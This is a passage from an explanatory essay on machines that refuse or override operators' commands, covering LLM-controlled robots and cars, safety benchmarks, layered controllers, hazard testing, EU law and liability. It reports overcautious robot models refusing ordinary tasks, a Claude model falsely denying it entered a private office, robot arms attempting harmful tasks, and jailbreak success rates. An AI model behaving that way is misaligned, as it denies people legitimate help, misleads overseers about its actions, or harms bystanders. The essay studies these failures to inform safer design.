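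Operators should know these rules before they need them. In guidance that BEA reproduces, the UN aviation agency ICAO advises pilots' medical examiners to keep no written record of what a pilot says about their mental health unless the examiners discover an immediate risk to flight safety. Examiners should explain this at the start so that the pilot can speak frankly. A carmaker could make a similar promise about what drivers say aloud, provided that it actually deletes the recordings.

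| Situation | Whom to tell | What to do about consent |
|---|---|---|
| The machine blocks a command and the operator corrects it | Nobody | No consent needed |
| The operator mentions suicide but is in no immediate danger | A crisis line or a contact they have chosen | Offer the call and let them decide |
| A patient refuses a medicine they need | The clinician, while there is still time to help | Tell the patient first |
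| The operator doesn't respond after a crash | Emergency services | Call after a short countdown |
| The operator's life is in immediate danger | Emergency services, and anyone nearby who can help | Call without consent; tell the operator if it is safe |
| Other people are in immediate danger | Whoever can protect them | Call without consent |

Help may take many minutes to arrive after a call, and sometimes nobody answers. Until someone arrives, the machine should keep blocking the dangerous command but leave safe ones available, as it would for a drunk driver.

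## Spoken commands to cars and robots run by language models

A spoken command can include a reason, which pressing a pedal can't convey. For example, a passenger can tell a car to hurry because a friend is bleeding. If a command doesn't include a reason, the machine can ask for one.

Speech also creates new difficulties. A short order can sound harmless because the danger lies several steps ahead. In an example from The Conversation, a child tells a robot to throw a ball out of a window. The ball may land in the yard, or it may make a passing driver swerve. The speaker may also be wrong about where the robot is. In Scientific American's *Why Robots Must Learn to Tell Us “No”*, the roboticists Gordon Briggs and Matthias Scheutz imagine a distracted owner who tells a robot to pour olive oil, thinking it has reached the dining table. The robot is still in the kitchen and pours the oil onto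 a hot stove, starting a fire. People can also argue with a refusal, sometimes using claims the machine can't check.

### Five checks before accepting an order

In 2015, Briggs and Scheutz presented a method that lets a robot reject an order and explain why. Ackerman, in *Researchers Teaching Robots How to Best Reject Orders from Humans*, lists the questions the robot has to answer first:

1. **Knowledge:** does it know how to do the task?
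2. **Ability:** is it physically able to do it?
3. **Timing:** can it do it now?
4. **Role:** does this person have the authority to order it?
5. **Permissibility:** would doing it break a rule, such as a rule against causing damage?

When a command fails a check, the robot can tell the person the specific reason, and the person can then supply what is missing. Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a 23-inch humanoid robot near the edge of a table. When someone told it to walk forward, it replied that there was no support ahead. When the person repeated the order, it replied that walking was unsafe. The person then promised to catch it and gave the order again, and the robot walked off the table into the person's arms.

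The order endangered the robot, not the person who gave it. The robot also had no way to check the promise, and Briggs and Scheutz acknowledge that someone could have tricked it into a damaging fall. A better robot could use a camera to look for outstretched arms, but a camera can't confirm "I'll be careful", the usual promise from operators who endanger themselves.

Briggs and Scheutz also describe a man who is late for work and tells his car to drive faster. He is reading his notes and doesn't know that the car has slowed down because of black ice. The car obeys, spins and hits an oncoming vehicle. If the ice limited braking to 1 m/s², the car would need 50 metres to stop from 10 m/s (36 km/h) and about 113 metres from 15 m/s (54 km/h). The car could stay at the lower speed while it explained this to him, and he would probably withdraw the order. If he insisted, it should still refuse,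 because the other driver has not accepted the risk.

The robots in Scheutz's laboratory had a general rule allowing them to refuse any action that could cause harm, according to The Conversation. Every car journey could cause harm, so a car with this rule could refuse to go anywhere. A car's rule needs a probability threshold, like the one calculated earlier for overriding a command.

A spoken objection can deter people from giving a command even when it contains no information about danger. Briggs and Scheutz asked people to order a robot to knock down a tower of cans that it had just built. When the robot obeyed without protest, everyone gave the order. When it protested, and eventually knelt and made a sobbing noise, 12 of 23 people left the tower standing. A car shouldn't plead like this, because pleading pressures passengers without telling them what they need to know about the ice.

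### From recognising danger to acting safely

Briggs and Scheutz had to program their robot's knowledge of the world explicitly. Language models learn much of it from text, including that oil burns. Some models now control robot arms directly. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) notes that GPT-6 Astra can do so without training on the particular robot.

Models have been fairly good at answering questions about danger for some time. Google DeepMind's first ASIMOV benchmark included questions based on hospital injury reports. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro both scored about 90% on these questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% on the whole benchmark. With one set of written rules to follow, its score on the injury questions rose to 94.67%.

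*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, by Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, presents ASIMOV-2.0, a harder version of the earlier test that adds videos of developing dangers and questions about what a particular robot's body can safely do. According to *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing robots, the models tested understood text better than video, none reasoned adequately about a specific robot's limits, and small models that run on the robot scored lower than large ones in the cloud. The lower scores of small models matter for cars, because a car that loses its connection in a tunnel can't use a model in the cloud. Both benchmarks test whether a model recognises danger, not whether it can decide if an adult may accept that danger.

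Recognising danger doesn't guarantee a refusal. Yin and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAgentBench*, gave nine agents, mostly running on GPT-4, hazardous tasks to plan in a simulated home. The best agent rejected 10% of them, and five agents rejected none. Many of the dangerous plans failed only because the agents planned badly. Yin and colleagues separate skill from caution with a simple model:

*P*(completing a hazardous task that the agent has not rejected) = *θ*(1 − *α*)

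Here *θ* is the agent's planning skill, measured by its success rate on safe tasks, and *α* is how far it avoids danger in other ways. Suppose an agent completes 60% of safe tasks and 45% of the hazardous tasks it accepts, so *α* is 25%. If its skill rises to 90% and *α* stays the same, it will complete about 68% of the hazardous tasks it accepts. A robot therefore does more harm as it becomes more capable, unless it also becomes more cautious.

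Wording affects refusals too. In *SafeMind* (2025), an agent running on the newer GPT-4o rejected 37% of hazardous tasks when the instructions were detailed, but only 13.3% when they were abstract.

Hundt, Azeem and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, tested for discrimination and safety, using tasks such as rescue and help at home. Zhu and colleagues cite this work as evidence that robots run by language models may follow hazardous instructions. The discrimination tests concern risks to people other than the operator, since a robot that discriminates in a rescue harms someone who may have given it no order.

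### Tests on real and simulated robots in 2026

In September 2026, the research group Robocurve published RoboHarm, a test of three models that controlled pairs of real robot arms. The models were MolmoAct2 and two general-purpose models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials of five hazardous tasks. Twenty of those refusals came from one model on one task.

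*AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) seems to use a different count, because 22 refusals without an attempt would leave an attempt rate of at most 93%. The tasks included stabbing a baby doll, which represents harm to someone else. Mixing bleach with other chemicals or putting a screwdriver in a toaster could also hurt the person who gave the order.

Zhu and colleagues tested a wider range of situations in RoboRisk, which has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a real arm. They counted potential harm, such as carrying a knife over someone's hand, as well as actual harm. Across six leading models, harm rates ranged from 9% for Gemini 4 Argon in simulation to 77% for Grok 4.7 on the real arm. Some of Grok's harm came from unstable movement rather than bad decisions.

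A few RoboRisk tasks endanger the person speaking. In one, the user tells the robot to move a hot pan onto a wooden board and then into their hands. In another, Claude Opus 5.5 put a pear on the plate of a user who had mentioned a pear allergy in the previous round. Gemini 4 Argon put several pills in a cup for someone who could take only one. The pear and the pills were the only failures of this kind that the researchers observed outside the two weakest models. But these examples don't test what a robot would do for someone who knows the risk and wants to take it. The user who asks for the hot pan, for instance, has probably forgotten that it is hot.

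The models were also too cautious in some situations. Four of the strongest never safely completed two tasks on the real arm: moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing someone a small knife. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol rarely declined such tasks. Dream-1, a model built for robots, caused no harm in 39 simulated runs but safely completed only 28% of them. After a user mentioned a peanut allergy, it wouldn't put down a plate. A robot that causes no harm can therefore still be a poor choice for someone who needs help in the kitchen.

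*Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models on the same six everyday situations, first as written questions and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in text, but with the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. A toddler who asks for a knife doesn't have the capacity to accept the risk. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these rates don't predict how often models would fail in real homes.

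All these tests used robots, mostly robotic arms, and none put a model in control of a moving car. So they are weak evidence of how a model would respond to a passenger who wants to go faster on ice.

### What AI developers' rules allow people to risk

*Claude's Constitution*, by Askell and Carlsmith, is Anthropic's statement of how it wants its Claude models to behave. Under it, Claude may express concern when a person wants to do something "legal but very dangerous", but should respect the person's right to decide. It also treats consent as relevant when information could harm only the user. This is close to Feinberg's position.

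Other passages favour more caution when Claude itself takes the action. Askell and Carlsmith generally consider it worse to cause harm directly than to help someone who then causes it, and give more weight to irreversible harm. They don't want Claude to take actions that could cause "severe or irreversible harm in the world", even if asked.

Suppose a climber asks Claude how to climb a cliff without a rope. Claude can warn them and then answer, and the climber still has hours to reconsider. Now suppose the climber is hanging from a robotic winch and tells Claude to release the rope. The climber's consent is the same, but Claude would cause the fall directly and nobody could undo it. Claude's constitution leaves Claude to judge how much these differences matter, so a manufacturer who wants a predictable winch has to write a more specific rule. The constitution also covers only Anthropic's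 general-access models, and some of the company's specialised models don't fully fit it.

OpenAI published a new version of its rules, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says five values now organise the document. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. Minimising harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering foreseeable consequences.

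For the climber on the winch, the values of agency and harm minimisation conflict. The 2025 version had a similar tension, since OpenAI (2025) aimed to maximise users' autonomy only as far as was "safe and feasible". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the two versions similar in philosophy. He complains that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in hard cases.

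### What carries over from advice to physical action

Some of these rules also work well for cars and robots. Askell and Carlsmith require Claude by default to tell users what it can't help with, whatever the business deploying it wants, so that they can look for help elsewhere. They also require it to give basic safety information when someone's life is at risk. A car that refuses to speed up should likewise tell the driver what it is refusing to do and give basic safety information if a life is at risk.

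Other assumptions about chatbots don't hold for cars and robots. When a chatbot refuses to answer, the user is usually no worse off than before, although Askell and Carlsmith warn that refusing is never automatically safe. A car that refuses to keep moving on a motorway may get its passenger killed. People also have a chance to notice bad advice, but a robot's mistake may injure them before they can react.

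A model's account of its own actions can be unreliable too. In Bhamidipaty and colleagues' simulations, Claude Fable 5.1 denied entering a private office in 62 of 100 runs, even though it knew or suspected that it had. Investigators should rely on a log that records the machine's movements independently of the model.

According to GRASP Lab's *What it will take to make AI-enabled robots safer* (2026), researchers at three universities argue in the journal *Science Robotics* that efforts to align AI with human values are dangerously inadequate for robots.

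### Separating the conversation from the controls

Designers can reduce these risks by dividing the work. The language model interprets the order, asks questions and proposes an action. A separate controller, simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly, enforces limits on speed, force and distance, for example with the safety filter described earlier. The model can request gentler driving for a passenger with a bad back, but nothing a passenger says should allow it to raise the limits.

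*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a technical report from Google DeepMind, describes such layers, with reasoning about danger and dialogue above lower-level systems such as collision avoidance. The lower layer is necessary because a model can miss a danger in plain view. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* warns that its models' ability to stop when people come near is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

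Speed is another reason. Zhu and colleagues cite an NVIDIA test in which GPT-6 Astra succeeded much more often than a specialised robot model but took about 285 times as long for each decision. In their own trials, a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, took about 20 seconds to review each step, enough time for a car travelling at 30 m/s to cover 600 metres.

The controller can't replace the model, because many dangers depend on what the robot is holding and where it puts it. A robot arm can follow a smooth, collision-free path and still lower a phone into water or a hot pan into someone's hands. If the controller has no heat sensor, only the model can prevent the burn.

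LEASH, the system that gives Zhu and colleagues' paper its name, adds a fast AI model that checks the order before the robot plans anything, then checks each proposed action, using the robot's cameras. It checks again before the robot opens its gripper or pours. In one test, it rejected a route that carried a cup of water over a laptop, and the robot planned a detour. The checks made runs only about 1.7% longer for the two models the researchers timed.

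| Model in simulation | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH | Safe but unfinished runs without LEASH | Safe but unfinished runs with LEASH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.2% | 0% | 9.8% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.5% | 1.4% | 9.4% | 19.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.1% | 5.8% | 15.9% | 14.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.2% | 12.7% | 15.6% | 36.2% |

For the first two models, LEASH removed nearly all the harm but roughly doubled the share of unfinished tasks. An unfinished task can mean excessive caution or clumsiness. When the slower GPT-6 Luna did the checking for GPT-6 Astra, there was still no harm and only 11.6% of runs were unfinished, so better judgement can reduce both harm and unfinished tasks.

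On the real arm, four models caused no harm with LEASH, but each did only 13 runs. A robot that caused harm 20% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of completing 13 runs harmlessly. LEASH also relies on an AI model's judgement, so it can't replace a controller with fixed limits.

Newer tests examine more of the system. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Google DeepMind introduced in July 2026, tests whether a model refuses unsafe actions and asks a person when it should, according to *gemini robotics er 2 explained*. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules. At that rate, someone who makes 200 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. A car or robot therefore needs a controller that arguments can't influence,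 even if its model resists nearly all of them.

### A passenger asks to get out on the motorway

Suppose a driverless car is travelling at 30 m/s when its passenger says, "Let me out here." The next exit is 3 kilometres away, or 100 seconds at that speed.

Askell and Carlsmith suggest imagining 1,000 people who send the same message and looking for the best response to all of them. Most of these passengers probably feel sick, need a toilet or have changed their minds about the journey. A few may be afraid of someone else in the car or have smelled smoke. Leaving the motorway suits nearly all of them, so the car should prepare to take the exit while it asks what is wrong. If it first waited ten seconds for an answer, it would travel 300 metres and might miss a nearer exit.

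If the passenger feels sick, the car can open a window and tell them it will stop in about a minute and a half. Most people would accept this in place of what they asked for. A passenger who is afraid of someone in the car may not want to explain aloud, so the screen should offer a silent way to ask for help.

If the passenger says they accept the risk and orders the car to stop in its lane, the car should refuse, because a stationary car and a person on foot would also endanger other drivers. It should give this reason once, show the time left to the exit and keep driving. After parking somewhere safe, it should let the passenger out, even if they plan to walk home in the rain. If they have said they want to walk into the traffic, the car should follow the earlier rules on calling for help.

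If the passenger reports smoke, waiting for the exit could kill them. Braking at 4 m/s², the car can stop on the hard shoulder in about 8 seconds. Suppose stopping there carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, and staying in a burning car until the exit carries a 1 in 5 risk. Stopping is then safer if more than 1 in 2,000 reports of smoke are true. The car should therefore stop without waiting for its own sensors to confirm the report.

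A passenger could lie about smoke to get out sooner, much as someone could have lied about catching Briggs and Scheutz's robot. The lie would only get them a stop on the hard shoulder, because the controller would still keep the doors locked until the car had stopped and then open only those facing away from traffic. The car should tell everyone to stand behind the barrier and call the emergency services. The doors also need mechanical handles that work whenever the car is stationary, since a fire may cut power to the language model and the locks.

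## Testing the response and assigning responsibility

Stopping for every report of smoke may be a sensible rule for a driverless car, but the car's designer can't know how well the rule works until people use the car. Testing can find many of the failures before then. Regulators and courts have to decide who is responsible for the rest.

### What to measure

Suppose a carmaker sells cars that refuse to accelerate when the driver seems to have hit the wrong pedal. In one year, drivers with the function switched on press the accelerator dangerously 1,600 times. The cars refuse 1,500 of those presses, along with 500 safe ones. Drivers then override 150 of the correct refusals and 450 of the false ones. Ten percent of owners have switched the function off.

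| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Missed interventions, as a share of dangerous commands | 100 / 1,600 | 6% |
| False interventions, as a share of refusals | 500 / 2,000 | 25% |
| Refusals that drivers override | 600 / 2,000 | 30% |
| Overrides that were right | 450 / 600 | 75% |
| Owners who switch the function off | Given | 10% |

The detector catches 94% of dangerous presses, but after overrides the function stops only 1,350 of the 1,600, or 84%. If the owners who switched the function off hit the wrong pedal as often as other owners, it stops 76% of dangerous presses across all the cars.

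An override rate of 30% could mean that drivers are reckless or that the detector is poor. Here three quarters of the overrides were right, so the carmaker should improve the detector. If most had been wrong, it should make the override harder to use by mistake.

The time left after a warning needs different treatment because an average can hide the worst cases. If warnings leave drivers three seconds on average but less than 1.5 seconds in one case out of ten, a driver who needs 1.5 seconds to react will be too late in those cases. LeClair and colleagues cite a scale that US Air Force test teams use for dives, in which more than 8 seconds to recover is routine, less than 2.5 is high risk, and less than 1.5 requires a trusted automatic recovery. Those crews are alert and expect the dive. For a disoriented private pilot, LeClair and colleagues would accept a takeover with 4 to 10 seconds left.

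False interventions are hard to count once the function is working, because nobody sees what the blocked command would have done. A carmaker can count them with a silent trial, in which the car obeys every press of the pedal and the software records those it would have refused. If the driver then pulls away safely, refusing would probably have been a false intervention. The trial reveals little about missed interventions, because few drivers will press the wrong pedal during it, so the carmaker also needs staged tests on a closed track and records of real crashes.

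### Finding the dangerous cases with STPA

Traditional hazard analysis works best when an accident starts with a broken part. At Bilbao nothing had broken, and the protection still stopped the pilots from raising the nose. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) looks for failures of this kind by treating an accident as a loss of control over the whole system, including the people in it. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply it to AI. The method has four steps:

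1. List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, showing who or what controls each part and what information comes back.
3. For each control action, ask how it could create a hazard if the machine gives it, withholds it, mistimes it, or stops it too soon or holds it too long.
4. Work out what could cause each of those failures.

For a car that refuses a driver's command to accelerate, the losses are injury to the driver or anyone else. The hazards include accelerating into something and being unable to leave a dangerous place. The driver sees the surroundings through the windscreen and controls the pedal, while the software receives data about the surroundings from sensors and controls the motor and brakes. The table covers the third step.

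| The refusal is | What could happen | What the design needs |
|---|---|---|
| Given when it should not be | The car is on a railway crossing, and the software treats the lowered barrier as a wall | A quick way for the driver to insist |
| Withheld when needed | The sensors miss a glass shopfront, and the car drives through it | A second type of sensor, and tests with glass, wire fences and people |
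| Too early | The car cuts power while the driver is edging into a tight space, and the driver switches the function off | A trigger that depends on how hard the driver presses |
| Too late | The car starts braking when it can no longer stop before the wall | A maximum response time |
| Stopped too soon | Power returns while the driver's foot is still on the accelerator | A refusal that lasts until the driver releases the pedal |
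| Held too long | The driver selects reverse to get clear, but the car still refuses to move | A refusal that applies only towards the obstacle |

Testers can calculate the maximum response time. If a stationary car 2 metres from a wall accelerates towards it at 3 m/s² and can brake at 8 m/s², it must start braking within about 0.98 seconds to avoid hitting it. That limit includes the time the software takes to recognise the danger and the time the brakes take to build up pressure.

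The fourth step often reveals causes that involve the driver and the software together. On the railway crossing, the driver sees a train and presses the pedal harder. The software cannot represent a train coming from the side, so it treats the harder press as more evidence of a pedal error. Both responses are reasonable given the information available to each. Testing the camera, the pedal or the brakes alone would not reveal this problem, so the carmaker should put a car between two lowered barriers and time how long an ordinary driver takes to get it out.

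Barrett and colleagues limit their work to simple systems and leave shared control between people and AI for later. A car that can refuse its driver's commands shares control with the driver, so their framework needs some adaptation here. STPA also doesn't estimate how often each failure will happen. A designer needs those estimates to judge whether a protection saves more people than it harms.

### Comparing lives saved with hazards added

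LeClair and colleagues propose a way to make that comparison for automatic ground collision avoidance in light aircraft. The FAA sponsored their certification roadmap but has not adopted it as policy. They borrow a measure called the risk ratio from systems that prevent mid-air collisions:

risk ratio = (collisions it can't prevent + collisions it tries and fails to prevent + collisions it causes) / collisions without the system

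A ratio of 0 would mean that no collisions remain, and a ratio of 1 would mean that the system makes no difference overall. If each collision is equally deadly, a ratio above 1 would mean that the system causes more deaths than it prevents.

They also distinguish nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed but acts when it didn't need to, from other false activations. They would allow about one nuisance activation per 1,000 hours of cruising over mountains, and up to one per 10 hours of continuous low flying there. The NASA software that would have intervened needlessly on over 30% of recorded flights would have done so at least 0.8 times an hour, eight times the looser limit, although recording errors explain part of that.

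An erroneous activation comes from a fault, such as a mistake in the terrain map. The proposed limit for erroneous activations that create a risk of collision is one per 100,000 hours in cruise and one per 10,000 hours near airports. These limits are loose compared with the rate of crashes the system is meant to prevent. Suppose light aircraft without the system fly into terrain once per million hours, about a tenth of the US rate for all fatal accidents in general aviation, and the system prevents 90% of those crashes. At the cruise limit, every million hours it would prevent 0.9 crashes and create ten situations with a risk of collision.

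| Share of those situations that end in a crash | Crashes per million hours | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2% | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 9% | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 2.1 | 2.1 |

The system therefore helps only if pilots recover from more than 91% of the situations it creates. LeClair and colleagues expect them to do so in clear daylight, given good alerts and a quick way to disconnect. In cloud, the pilot must first check other instruments to tell whether the system is wrong. Near an airport, at the looser limit, the system would do net harm if even 1 in 100 of these situations ended in a crash, which is a strong reason to suppress activations there, as LeClair and colleagues suggest.

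Flight tests can't show that a system meets such limits. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 100,000 hours would take about 300,000 hours without an erroneous activation. The roadmap's test programme flew 61.3 hours, and even a perfect record would show only that the rate was below about one per 20 hours. LeClair and colleagues therefore want Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly varied conditions, and a sensitivity analysis, which shows how much the result depends on the assumptions. The simulation still has to include the right faults. It would have found the Qantas flaw only if some runs contained two bursts of bad data 1.2 seconds apart.

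The risk ratio also counts every death equally. LeClair and colleagues want a stricter limit on failures that add danger than on failed rescues, in keeping with the rule that such a system must first do no harm.

### What European law requires in December 2026

The amended text of the EU's AI Act in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system be able to understand its limits, notice when it goes wrong, override or disregard its output, and stop it in a safe state. The Act treats AI as high-risk when, for example, it is a safety component in certain regulated products. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), new wording exempts AI that serves only convenience or performance, unless its failure would endanger people. AI that refuses dangerous commands serves a safety purpose, so that exemption does not apply to it.

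Article 14 doesn't bind anyone yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed it because standards and national authorities were not ready. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to a list of sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Makers can keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as they don't significantly change its design.

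Even then, most of the machines that could refuse an operator's command will come under other rules:

| Machine | Where the oversight requirements come from | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical pump with high-risk AI | Article 14 directly | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Factory machine | Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027, with AI requirements due by 2 August 2028 |
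| Aircraft | Aviation rules, which must take the AI Act's requirements into account | Detailed AI rules are still proposals |
| Car | Vehicle approval rules, which must also take them into account | Existing vehicle rules apply |

EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that protection for machinery workers will depend on the AI requirements the Commission writes. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3* reproduces the legal instruction for the Commission to keep protection consistent with the AI Act.

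The European Union's Machinery Regulation already requires stop controls to take priority over start controls, and emergency stops to work in every operating mode. Releasing an emergency stop must not restart the machine. Guards must "not be easy to by-pass", but should allow essential work such as maintenance.

For aviation, EASA (2026) describes detailed specifications on trustworthy AI it proposed in November 2025 and a draft concept paper from June 2026. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second rule proposal would follow in 2026. EASA warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, and tells authorities to ask whether the human's expected role is realistic when things go wrong. The emergency procedure for frozen A321 vanes would have been hard to justify by that test. The EASA draft also covers advanced automation, where the human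 may be remote or absent.

### When the right to override meets the duty to prevent misuse

Article 14 requires that people can override the system and that human oversight aims to reduce risks from "reasonably foreseeable misuse". SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight* defines this as unintended use that may result from foreseeable human behaviour. Such behaviour includes mistaking the accelerator for the brake and overriding every refusal out of habit. The car can't prevent this misuse if the driver can always override it, but without any override, nobody could correct the car when it is wrong.

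Article 14 doesn't state which duty comes first, and no court has had to decide. But its wording leaves makers some discretion. It gives the power to override to the people assigned to oversee the system, "as appropriate and proportionate". On a hospital ward that could be a nurse, so a patient would not automatically have a right to force an extra dose. The stop requirement protects the ability to halt the machine but gives no right to make it move.

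A lone driver is a harder case because the operator and the overseer are the same person. The Machinery Regulation offers a useful model. When a machine must run with a guard disabled, the regulation lets the worker do the job, but only under safer conditions. It requires a mode that disables all other modes, moves the machine only while the worker holds a control, keeps the risk low, and prevents contact with a sensor from starting a movement.

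A car could do something similar. If the driver releases the accelerator and presses it again, the car could move at up to 10 km/h until the obstacle is behind it, as long as it detects no person in the way. At 10 km/h, it would clear 8 metres of railway crossing in about three seconds, and a driver who had mistaken the pedals would hit the wall slowly.

### Who answers for the harm

*Benavides v. Tesla* is the closest decided case on a machine that obeyed its operator. According to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026), George McGee drove his Tesla through a Florida intersection at about 62 mph in 2019 while bending down to look for his phone. He hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla said after the trial that McGee's foot was on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control.

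In August 2025 a jury found Tesla partly responsible for a death. WSHB's *Benavides v. Tesla* calls this the first US verdict to hold Tesla liable for a death tied directly to Autopilot's operation. The damages included $200 million to punish the company. The trial judge upheld the verdict, but Tesla's appeal was still pending in August 2026.

Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) points out that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) opposes a duty to adopt safety features that are not standard in the industry. That argument would protect a maker whose cars respond to every press of the accelerator, as long as its rivals' cars do too. It would make the law more predictable, but makers could then wait for a rival to adopt a safety feature first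 without risking liability.

A company's statements to its customers also matter. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 video, later revealed as staged, in which Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was there only for legal reasons. A maker that advertises this way will find it harder to argue that inattention was unforeseeable.

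The people who sued Tesla were bystanders and a bereaved family. An operator hurt by their own command would usually have a weaker claim, because many courts reduce damages by the claimant's share of the fault.

When a machine overrides a correct command, the maker is the natural party to hold responsible, since its design replaced the operator's decision. In the best-known example, the 737 MAX, Boeing accepted liability in November 2021 for compensating the families of those killed on the Ethiopian flight. Because it did so by agreement, no court had to rule on how to divide blame between a protection system and its pilots. An airline or plant owner could share liability if it had ignored a faulty sensor.

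No reported decision appears to cover an operator who overruled a correct refusal and was hurt. The operator would probably bear most of the responsibility if the machine had explained the danger and the override was deliberate. A driver who accepts liability before an override, as Slavkovik and colleagues require, can't sign away the rights of a cyclist outside the car, and that acceptance may not fully protect the maker from the driver's own claims either. If a quarter of the car's refusals were false, as in the earlier example, the driver's lawyer could argue that the driver had learned to ignore them.

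### What the event log must hold

All these disputes depend on what the operator commanded and what the machine did with it. For each intervention, override or crash, the log should record:

- the operator's original input, before any software changed it
- the sensor readings, including any that the software rejected
- the predicted harm, the estimated probability, and the software version and thresholds in use
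- each warning, with the times it started and stopped
- the machine's action and the operator's response
- whether the protection was on, off or bypassed, and who had changed it
- any message to a third party

The record should start at least 30 seconds before the event, because a driver's earlier movements help show whether a command was a slip or a choice. It should also include refusals that the driver accepted without complaint. A log of crashes alone would contain only the system's failures, which are not enough to calculate the measures in the first table.

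The AI requirements for machinery must reflect the AI Act's articles on logs, monitoring after sale and reports of serious incidents. Those rules don't settle every question about access. A reasonable division would be:

| Reader | What they may read | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Everything about their own commands | On request |
| Accident investigator | The full record | After a serious accident or near miss |
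| Maker | Interventions and overrides, without names | To find and correct faults |
| Employer | Whether a protection was off or bypassed | Workers know in advance |
| Police, insurer or opponent in a lawsuit | The period around the event | Consent or a court order |

The maker should not be the only party able to decode the log, since the maker may be the defendant. The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets courts order a company to disclose evidence and, if it does not, presume that its product was defective. The directive is due to apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026.

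Routine records should be deleted after a few weeks, before they build up into a history of someone's driving, but crash records should be kept until any claim is over.
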